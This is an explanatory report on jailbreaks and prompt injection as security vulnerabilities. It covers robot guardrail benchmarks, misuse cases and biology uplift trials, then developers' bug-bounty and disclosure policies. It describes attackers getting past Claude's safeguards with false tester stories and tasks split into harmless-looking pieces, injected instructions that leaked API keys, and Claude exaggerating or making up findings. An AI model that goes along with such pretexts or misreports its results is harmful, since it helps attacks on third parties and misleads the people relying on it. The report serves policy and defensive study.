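More recent tests show that safeguards help but leave considerable risk. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five jailbreak methods on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. Without an added safeguard, the harmful outcome occurred in 47.7% of attempts. A classifier that checked the instructions before the robot made a plan reduced this to 19.7%. When the classifier also received the robot's camera image, the figure rose to 32.4%, possibly because the extra information diluted the warning signs in the text. Safeguards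 that check individual movements can step in only after the robot has carried out part of its plan.

Checking the wording of a command is also less useful for a robot because the danger depends on its surroundings. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same action can be safe in one physical situation and dangerous in another. For example, a command to move forward two metres is harmless unless someone is in the way. This is a good reason to give robots physical limits that apply whatever the model outputs, such as a low top speed near people.

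Robots can also receive instructions from strangers. Misleading text on a sign or poster can hijack a robot's decisions when its cameras capture the text, according to research described by UC Santa Cruz (2026). In their conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported using prompt injection against a humanoid robot's AI agent to gain full control of the robot's software.

### Case C under the definitions

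In case C, a stranger's email makes an employee's assistant send confidential figures to an outside address. This is a vulnerability under all four definitions applied to cases A and B. The figures leave the company, so confidentiality is lost. The stranger violates an obvious security policy, gains something otherwise unavailable to them, and causes an adverse effect. The Copilot flaw was a similar real case, although Copilot could not send emails, so the data had to leave by another route.

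The vulnerability belongs to the product, which combines private data, a way to send that data out, and a model that can be confused. It is still a vulnerability even though models are prone to this by design. The assistant was following instructions, but the stranger had no right to give it any. The same model in a chat window with no mailbox would be just as easy to confuse, but it would have no figures to leak.

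The company can therefore fix case C without fixing the model. Under the rule David C endorses, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could not look up confidential figures or send them anywhere. A weaker option is to have the assistant ask the employee to confirm every outgoing message, as OpenAI's agents do for certain important actions. This works only if the employee reads the request carefully. Even under the stricter rule, a stranger's email could distort the summary the employee reads.

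## How much harm do jailbreaks make possible?

The danger in case B depends on whether criminals use jailbreaks and how much a jailbroken model adds to what they could already do. Most reports of real misuse come from the companies whose models were misused. These reports describe what happened but cannot show what the attackers would have achieved without the model, which controlled trials try to measure.

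### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a jailbreak used in a serious crime. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

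People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group did have to get past Claude's safety training, which should have made it refuse to attack anyone. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. An honest tester might have made many of the same requests.

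Anthropic could read the group's exchanges with Claude, which makes this better evidence than a rumour or a boast on a criminal forum. But the report names no victims and prints none of the prompts, so outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure. It does include unflattering details about the product. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check its results.

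Claude mainly helped the group work faster and at a larger scale. The group was well funded and relied mostly on free hacking tools, so it could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude by using more staff.

### Misuse with and without a bypass

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

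Several cases involve hacking on a scale that used to require a team. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite it until they didn't. AI made familiar attacks easier to carry out, and according to Anthropic, none of these operations needed an entirely new technique.

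These accounts rarely explain whether the hackers had to deceive Claude. The activist used stolen API keys, which let software use a model through someone else's paid account but do not by themselves stop the model from refusing requests. The cases are therefore good evidence that people do harm with AI, but much weaker evidence that they needed jailbreaks to do it.

The report says more about safeguards in its weapons and biology cases:

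| Case | What Claude contributed | Did the users get past a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons team in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Yes, sometimes. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but others got through after the team hid its purpose and split up the work |
| Procurement manager in Russia | Supplier searches, and emails that hid who the buyers were | No. Each request looked like ordinary office work |
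| Research on making chikungunya virus more transmissible | At first nothing, later some editing of research documents | Partly. A classifier blocked the original grant application, but later documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function |
| Bird flu research | Study planning and data analysis | No. The researcher used older or weaker models with lighter safeguards |
| Grant application on relatives of smallpox | A full draft in about an hour | No. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
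| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Software for designing new molecules, and progress reports | No. The work was largely outside what the classifier is meant to block |

The Yemeni case is the clearest example of a successful bypass. The team went on to test-fire a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the team was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the team ever produced a working weapon.

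The biology cases are harder to interpret. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In the two toxin projects, the classifier worked as intended. It was designed to keep novices away from information about known weapons, but these users were experts designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Nobody defeated a safeguard, so there was no jailbreak, even if the research later turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot identify a user's intentions in such technical work, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological help only to vetted users.

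In a larger sample, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had closed for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the percentage does not separate those who used a jailbreak from those who simply asked.

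There is less evidence about armed groups. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also say Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If the report is right, a violent group thinks jailbreaks are worth learning, but the report doesn't establish whether the jailbroken models gave useful answers or whether the group could have found the same information elsewhere.

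### How much models help beginners in biology

People fear that a model could replace the years of training needed to make biological weapons. Researchers test this by giving one group of beginners a model and the internet, and another group only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to spend eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives some idea of how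 much a very good jailbreak would help a beginner.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from much less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The AI group showed signs of a smaller benefit. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

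Models helped much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 beginners difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself rose somewhat less. On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them.

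The AI group had no advantage on one long virology task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit of using AI, since participants no longer had to find the paper themselves. If so, models help beginners partly by pointing them to relevant papers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because these participants may have bypassed the safeguards easily or may never have met one, since many of the questions were ordinary biology. The figure does suggest that people can get a lot of dual-use help without any skill at jailbreaking.

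*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, compares the two studies and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible because a written answer cannot give a beginner manual skill or experience of what healthy cells look like. For the same reason, a high score on a written test is weak evidence that someone could make a weapon.

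The results may already be out of date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials since 2023 (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Two trials from 2024 found no significant benefit. A later one found that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the weaker Sonnet 4. Hong and Zhang and their colleagues also used models from 2025. In its 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says those older models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer offer this assurance about its current models.

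### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

As the tests by Cunningham and colleagues showed, a jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a way to measure this loss:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. The calculation leaves out requests that the model still refuses, so it measures only how good the answers are.

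Grading a model's instructions for building a bomb is difficult and dangerous, so the researchers made models refuse harmless math and biology questions, then jailbroke them and graded the answers. Jailbreaks that prevented refusals about equally well differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Some barely reduced it, while one that rewrote the question reduced accuracy in math by as much as 92%.

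More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when set to reason for as long as possible. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised questions that weaker ones can't. This may also explain why Claude Opus 4, the older model that Cunningham and colleagues tested, lost much more.

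The most effective jailbreak in a study by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic was an automated attack that searches for text to put in front of a request. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. In a separate test, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

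There are three reasons to be cautious about these averages. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so a real attacker could not use them on the protected models. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, which assumes a skilled attacker. Finally, answering multiple-choice questions is easier than carrying out a project. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to complete a longer task by itself, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. This loss of performance may therefore still protect against the kind of long, independent work that Claude did for the espionage group, although that group used a simple false story rather than an elaborate disguise.

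### What attackers can get without a jailbreak

Comparing a jailbroken model with the internet alone overstates how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, because an attacker who can't jailbreak the best model can use a slightly older or weaker one.

The main alternative to a jailbreak is a model with downloadable weights, whose refusals users can remove. The research group Epoch AI estimated on its *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute had put GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

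Attackers may not have to remove a model's refusals. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

These models can already be used to do serious damage. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to analyze such fixes and write attacks on the flaws they repaired. The model produced working attacks for six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to produce. A criminal could do the same without a jailbreak, and no company could stop them by closing their account.

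Still, a six-month gap can be large if a big advance falls within it. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Jailbreaking one of those closed models would have given an attacker more cyber ability than any model they could download.

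A rough calculation suggests that a jailbroken model keeps part of this lead. On four of the five question sets in the biology tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of an ordinary Opus 4.5, a model about three months older. If cyber work is similar, a jailbroken model would still be a few months ahead of the best open one. The 40% loss on the longer task could easily eliminate that lead, so how much of it remains probably depends on the jailbreak and the task.

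Attackers' behavior is mixed evidence of how much harm jailbreaks make possible. When Claude refused a request, the platform behind the chikungunya research automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. But other people went to great trouble to use Claude. One criminal tried and failed to reach an unreleased version by more than a dozen routes. These people may have wanted a better model, or just free computing power from stolen accounts. Anthropic sees only the attackers who chose Claude, so its reports can't show how many have moved to models they run themselves.

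Some developers now measure a model's risk by comparing it with other models instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant. The choice of comparison also affects how severity scales score a jailbreak, and it mattered in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, when testers tried the reported findings on other models.

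### Costs to companies that offer models

Jailbreaks can also hurt the companies that build or deploy a model, since a victim of a crime might sue over the help the model gave. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this may discourage developers from acknowledging reports of jailbreaks, because a written record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff prove negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, then retreated after a public backlash. Developers evidently take the risk of such lawsuits seriously, though their lobbying is weak evidence of who would win in court.

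Damage to a developer's reputation is hard to measure. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this tempts them to play down its severity. The largest known commercial cost of a reported jailbreak came in June 2026, when a government forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

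Case A is more complicated when the user is a child. Suppose a pupil jailbreaks a school's homework chatbot that is meant to refuse sexual content. As in case A, the text appears only in the pupil's own chat, but the safeguard was there to protect the pupil. The school may have broken a promise to parents, and perhaps a legal duty, so it has a good reason to fix the problem even though the pupil is hardly an adversary in the usual sense. The trials and misuse reports described here do not measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

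The best-documented harm to businesses in Anthropic's 2026 report came from stolen credentials and prompt injection. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and the system revealed the company's API keys for several AI providers. The criminal used the keys for further attacks and tried similar techniques on about thirty other AI companies in four days. This is a real example of case C, in which the victims lost secrets and computing worth money.

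### Evidence on cases A and B

Concern about case B is justified, most clearly for hacking. In the espionage campaign, the attackers used a false story to get a model to do most of the work of breaking into real organisations. The rocket team in Yemen also obtained help that safeguards were supposed to withhold. The evidence on biological weapons is still mostly about what might happen. Models help beginners a great deal with written problems, but the one large laboratory trial did not find that they helped more people complete the work.

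Open-weight models limit how long any safeguard can matter. If they stay six to seven months behind closed models, blocking a dangerous ability in a closed model delays wide access to it by about that long. The delay is useful if defenders use it well, for instance by finding and repairing flaws with the same model before attackers can look for them. A jailbreak does the most harm in the first weeks after a major advance, because it removes nearly all of that delay.

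Hardly any of this evidence concerns users who get a chatbot to write slurs. The closest case is propaganda, where the text itself is meant to do harm. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted few real readers. Any harm depended on publishing the text under false names, which makes this case very different from generating insults in a private chat.

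## Who counts jailbreaks as vulnerabilities today?

Most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, though OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Someone who discovers how to read other people's chatbot conversations can usually report it to the developer's security team and may earn a reward, but someone who discovers a jailbreak often can't report it the same way.

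### Google's exclusion

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. Its published table of eligible reports listed four kinds of prompt attack, of which Google accepted three: hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account, prompt injections that feed into decisions affecting other users, and extraction of an opening prompt that contains sensitive information. Google excluded the fourth, producing false or forbidden content "in your own session", and gave jailbreaks as the example. It also excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is already online.

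Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave Google's three reasons:

1. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess.
2. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same one.
3. A model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be infeasible.

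They added that jailbreaks still have "real, negative effects", and that Google planned to offer selected researchers grants to study them.

The first reason applies much better to case A, the page of slurs, than to case B, where the people at risk are not using the product. The second is a practical problem with running a bounty and is irrelevant to whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The third would also apply to prompt injection, which attackers can word in endless ways, yet Google accepted prompt injections that changed a victim's account.

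In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme. It excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme still covered attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so a prompt injection with one of those effects would presumably qualify, even though the exclusions look stricter than the 2023 rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* puts the top reward at $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Google said a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked people to use the reporting buttons inside its products.

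Google pays for reports of some problems that it does not consider security vulnerabilities. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover "abuse risks", which are product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone misuses them. Under the rules, a security vulnerability involves a loophole that needs a fix, whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google tries to stop people from exploiting them at scale. A jailbreak that scammers use every day seems to fit this description, but Google treats jailbreaks as content issues.

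Google had argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagreed in an August 2026 reply, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's two reporting buttons. One let them mark an answer as unsafe, but nobody acknowledged the report and they couldn't track it. The other led to a form for unlawful content, which warned that filing it did not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to describe how the jailbreak worked. This is a serious gap, because a company that sees only one bad answer may block that answer and leave the jailbreak usable for everything else.

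### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft's current classification for AI systems lists security vulnerabilities separately from content problems. Microsoft rates the severity of security vulnerabilities by their impact. For example, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is one level lower, "important", if the user has to click on something first.

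The second list covers content such as hate speech, sexual material and help with weapons. Microsoft decides only whether to investigate these reports and gives them no severity rating. It considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the original scheme in 2023, treated a manipulated answer that only the attacker could see as out of scope. Microsoft now says it welcomes reports about safety and harm to society. Case A would fall under its categories for hate speech and inappropriate language, and Case B under weapons or "malicious uses", which covers content that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm. Case C would be a security vulnerability, rated critical or important.

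The two lists only partly follow Microsoft's 2024 advice to judge a jailbreak by its consequences. Stealing a mailbox gets a severity rating, but detailed help with a nerve agent does not, even though its consequences could be far worse. If consequences determine severity, the second list needs ratings too.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate programmes

OpenAI excludes general bypasses of its content rules from its public Safety Bug Bounty when they have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the company also runs private campaigns for certain kinds of harm.

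One of these campaigns, announced in April 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single prompt had to get the model to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI chose the participants from applicants and specialists it already trusted. A non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications. OpenAI later made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

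OpenAI pays a basic reward of up to $30,000 for a critical security flaw in a core product, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional flaw, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It therefore offers more for a biological jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, even though it excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

Anthropic's security bounty rules, published in May 2026, cover its infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays accepted applicants for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers and reveal detailed, harmful biological information. Everyone in the programme works on the same set of questions, which makes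 jailbreaks easier to compare and partly addresses Google's objection that their impact is hard to assess.

The third programme began after the US government acted on a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms, which are much more open than those for biology.

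| | Flaws in Anthropic's software | Biological universal jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | None in the published rules | Required | None |
| Publication | Once Anthropic agrees to the timing | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

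Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. After the government intervened, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks credibly. Another possible explanation is that biological jailbreaks are more dangerous to publish. A working prompt can spread quickly, and a variation may still work after the company retrains its classifiers.

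That is a good argument for keeping the prompt and the model's answers secret, but a weaker one for hiding that a jailbreak existed, because policymakers and other developers may need to know. Google's reward programmes, by contrast, ask for reasonable notice before publication but don't require secrecy. As Brown and Jaycox put it, "we buy bugs, not silence". A researcher with a biological jailbreak may therefore have to choose between a company that pays but restricts publication and one that neither pays nor restricts it.

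Researchers can also earn money from jailbreaks outside the developers' own programmes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

### Meta and SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. These programmes focus on conventional problems, such as stolen company data, access to other users' accounts and faulty logins.

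SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to find out and could not safely publish the jailbreak to force a response.

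### A survey of 264 companies

The rules of the largest developers are better known than those of the many companies that build products with AI. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), researchers at the University of Edinburgh examined 264 companies from AI product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites publish security contacts.

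They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted these by subject. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely, so the categories do not seem to depend much on who applied them. They also used archived pages to track changes up to August 2025.

The researchers placed the companies in three groups:

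- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%)** clarified how they handle AI flaws.
- **Silent (115 companies, 44%)** accepted security reports but had no rules about AI.
- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%)** refused reports about AI or had no way to report any flaw.

These names can be misleading. Only seven of the 103 restrictive companies specifically refused AI flaws, and the researchers could not find a reporting channel for the other 96. Google and Meta were both in the proactive group, though neither accepted jailbreaks. A silent company may still act on a report. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code through its programming agent.

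The policies were much more likely to accept a report about stolen data than one about a jailbreak:

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eleven mentions of jailbreaking are too few to reliably estimate a rate for the industry. But the pattern fits the larger developers' rules, which more readily accept attacks that harm another user's data or account.

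Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems in general. Eight said the problem had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. The second reason is close to the instruction-following view. Five said they could not reproduce such problems reliably, which is difficult when the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Brown and Jaycox describe staff at Google trying to work out whether a report was wrong or the problem appeared only once in a hundred attempts. Only two companies in the survey argued they could not patch the problem. One was OpenAI, which said that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

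Piao and colleagues suggest that people now expect software to do more to prevent harm. Nobody expects a spell checker to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. But most makers of spell checkers never promised to block abuse, whereas chatbot developers advertise their safeguards and train their models to refuse. A spell checker is therefore a better comparison for a product without such safeguards.

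The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They say most of the incidents concern content safety, but their figures put the share below half. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation 15%, or 41% in total. Grouping toxic content with false or misleading information instead gives 47%. Only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities.

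This comparison shows that people often complain about a kind of problem that few companies let them report as a vulnerability. The figures do not show how often jailbreaks cause harm, because a chatbot can state a falsehood or insult someone without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The database also relies on news reports and public submissions, so it probably misses many security flaws that companies fix quietly.

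### Registries and lists of attacks

A flaw that a company refuses to treat as a vulnerability may still appear in a public registry. The best-known registry, the CVE catalogue, includes the Copilot flaw of 2025. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists some flaws that already have CVE numbers and some that apparently do not. One entry, whose title includes a CVE number, is for a Cursor flaw that let an attacker write files by planting instructions in documentation. Another, from February 2026, is for a jailbreak that worked on several models, and its title gives no CVE number.

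CERT/CC could in principle accept a jailbreak under its policy-based definition of a vulnerability. It passes reports between researchers and affected companies through a system called VINCE. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and public notes about AI flaws. Its experts first decide whether each report warrants a coordinated response, so a reported jailbreak may not get a CVE number. A jailbreak that affects no other user's data would be a harder case than the Cursor flaw.

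Unlike registries, lists of attack types describe methods rather than vulnerabilities in particular products. OWASP's list, which puts jailbreaking under prompt injection, has the most direct effect on reporting. Piao and colleagues found that HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have added OWASP's categories to their report forms. A researcher can therefore file a report under an AI category even if the company's policy does not mention AI, but the company can still reject the report.

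MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and reports of real incidents, and NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2023, Microsoft said its own categories had much in common with these two and with OWASP's list, but did not always match them one to one. At the time, Microsoft did not accept an attack as a vulnerability if only the attacker could see the manipulated answer. An attack can therefore belong to a recognised type without a company accepting it as a vulnerability.

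### Reporting a "flaw" instead

Some researchers want to avoid the dispute over the word "vulnerability" by using the broader term "flaw". Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a disclosure process for all kinds of AI flaws, with an independent panel to settle disagreements. A later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called on developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and give researchers legal protection.

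Ghosh and other researchers then built a reporting tool on these ideas. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This closely resembles CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy does not have to be a *security* policy. All three cases would count as flaws. Even a page of slurs would count if the developer forbids it, whether or not that ban is a security rule.

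Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers commonly say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". By these definitions, part of the disagreement about jailbreaks comes from two professions using different words for the same thing. The disagreement is not only about terminology, though, because the choice of word also affects which team handles the report.

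Before building the tool, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields at OpenAI's security programme to 53 at MITRE ATLAS. Most had a field for the model's name but not for other details that developers need, such as its version or whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently a company has to respond.

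The researchers also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. A jailbreak often works on more than one company's model, so the person who finds it may have to fill out several long forms. Anthropic, for instance, asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company.

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one, which works as follows:

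1. The user answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The form shows only the fields relevant to those answers. Six are required, and the longest version has about 30.
3. The software produces a report that other computer systems can read, and the user can download it without FLARE-AI storing a copy.
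4. The software suggests developers, security organisations and databases that should receive the report, and the user chooses among them.

FLARE-AI includes a question about child sexual abuse material because possessing it can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. It directs users reporting such material to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material itself. Microsoft's security team cannot accept such reports either. This problem is unusual for a disclosure system, since a researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw can normally keep proof of it.

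The paper appeared in June 2026 and the tool on 1 July. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly when the tool launched. The tool connects to VINCE, among other systems. Longpre and colleagues interviewed 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions, but had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

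Routing a report also does not oblige the recipient to act on it. A company that excludes jailbreaks can reject even a well-written report. The broader word makes a jailbreak easier to report, but the company still decides whether to reward the researcher or fix the problem.

### Practical effects of the classification

Whether a company pays for reports of a problem depends more on whether it has created a programme for that problem than on whether it uses the word "vulnerability". Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one. These figures cover every kind of AI flaw the programmes accept, so they do not show how much a typical jailbreak earns.

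Legal protection is more closely tied to a programme's scope. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic's security programme has one, but it covers people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under a policy that excludes jailbreaks, so a jailbreaker could reasonably doubt that it applies to them. This matters because testing a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and US courts have not settled whether it also breaks computer crime law.

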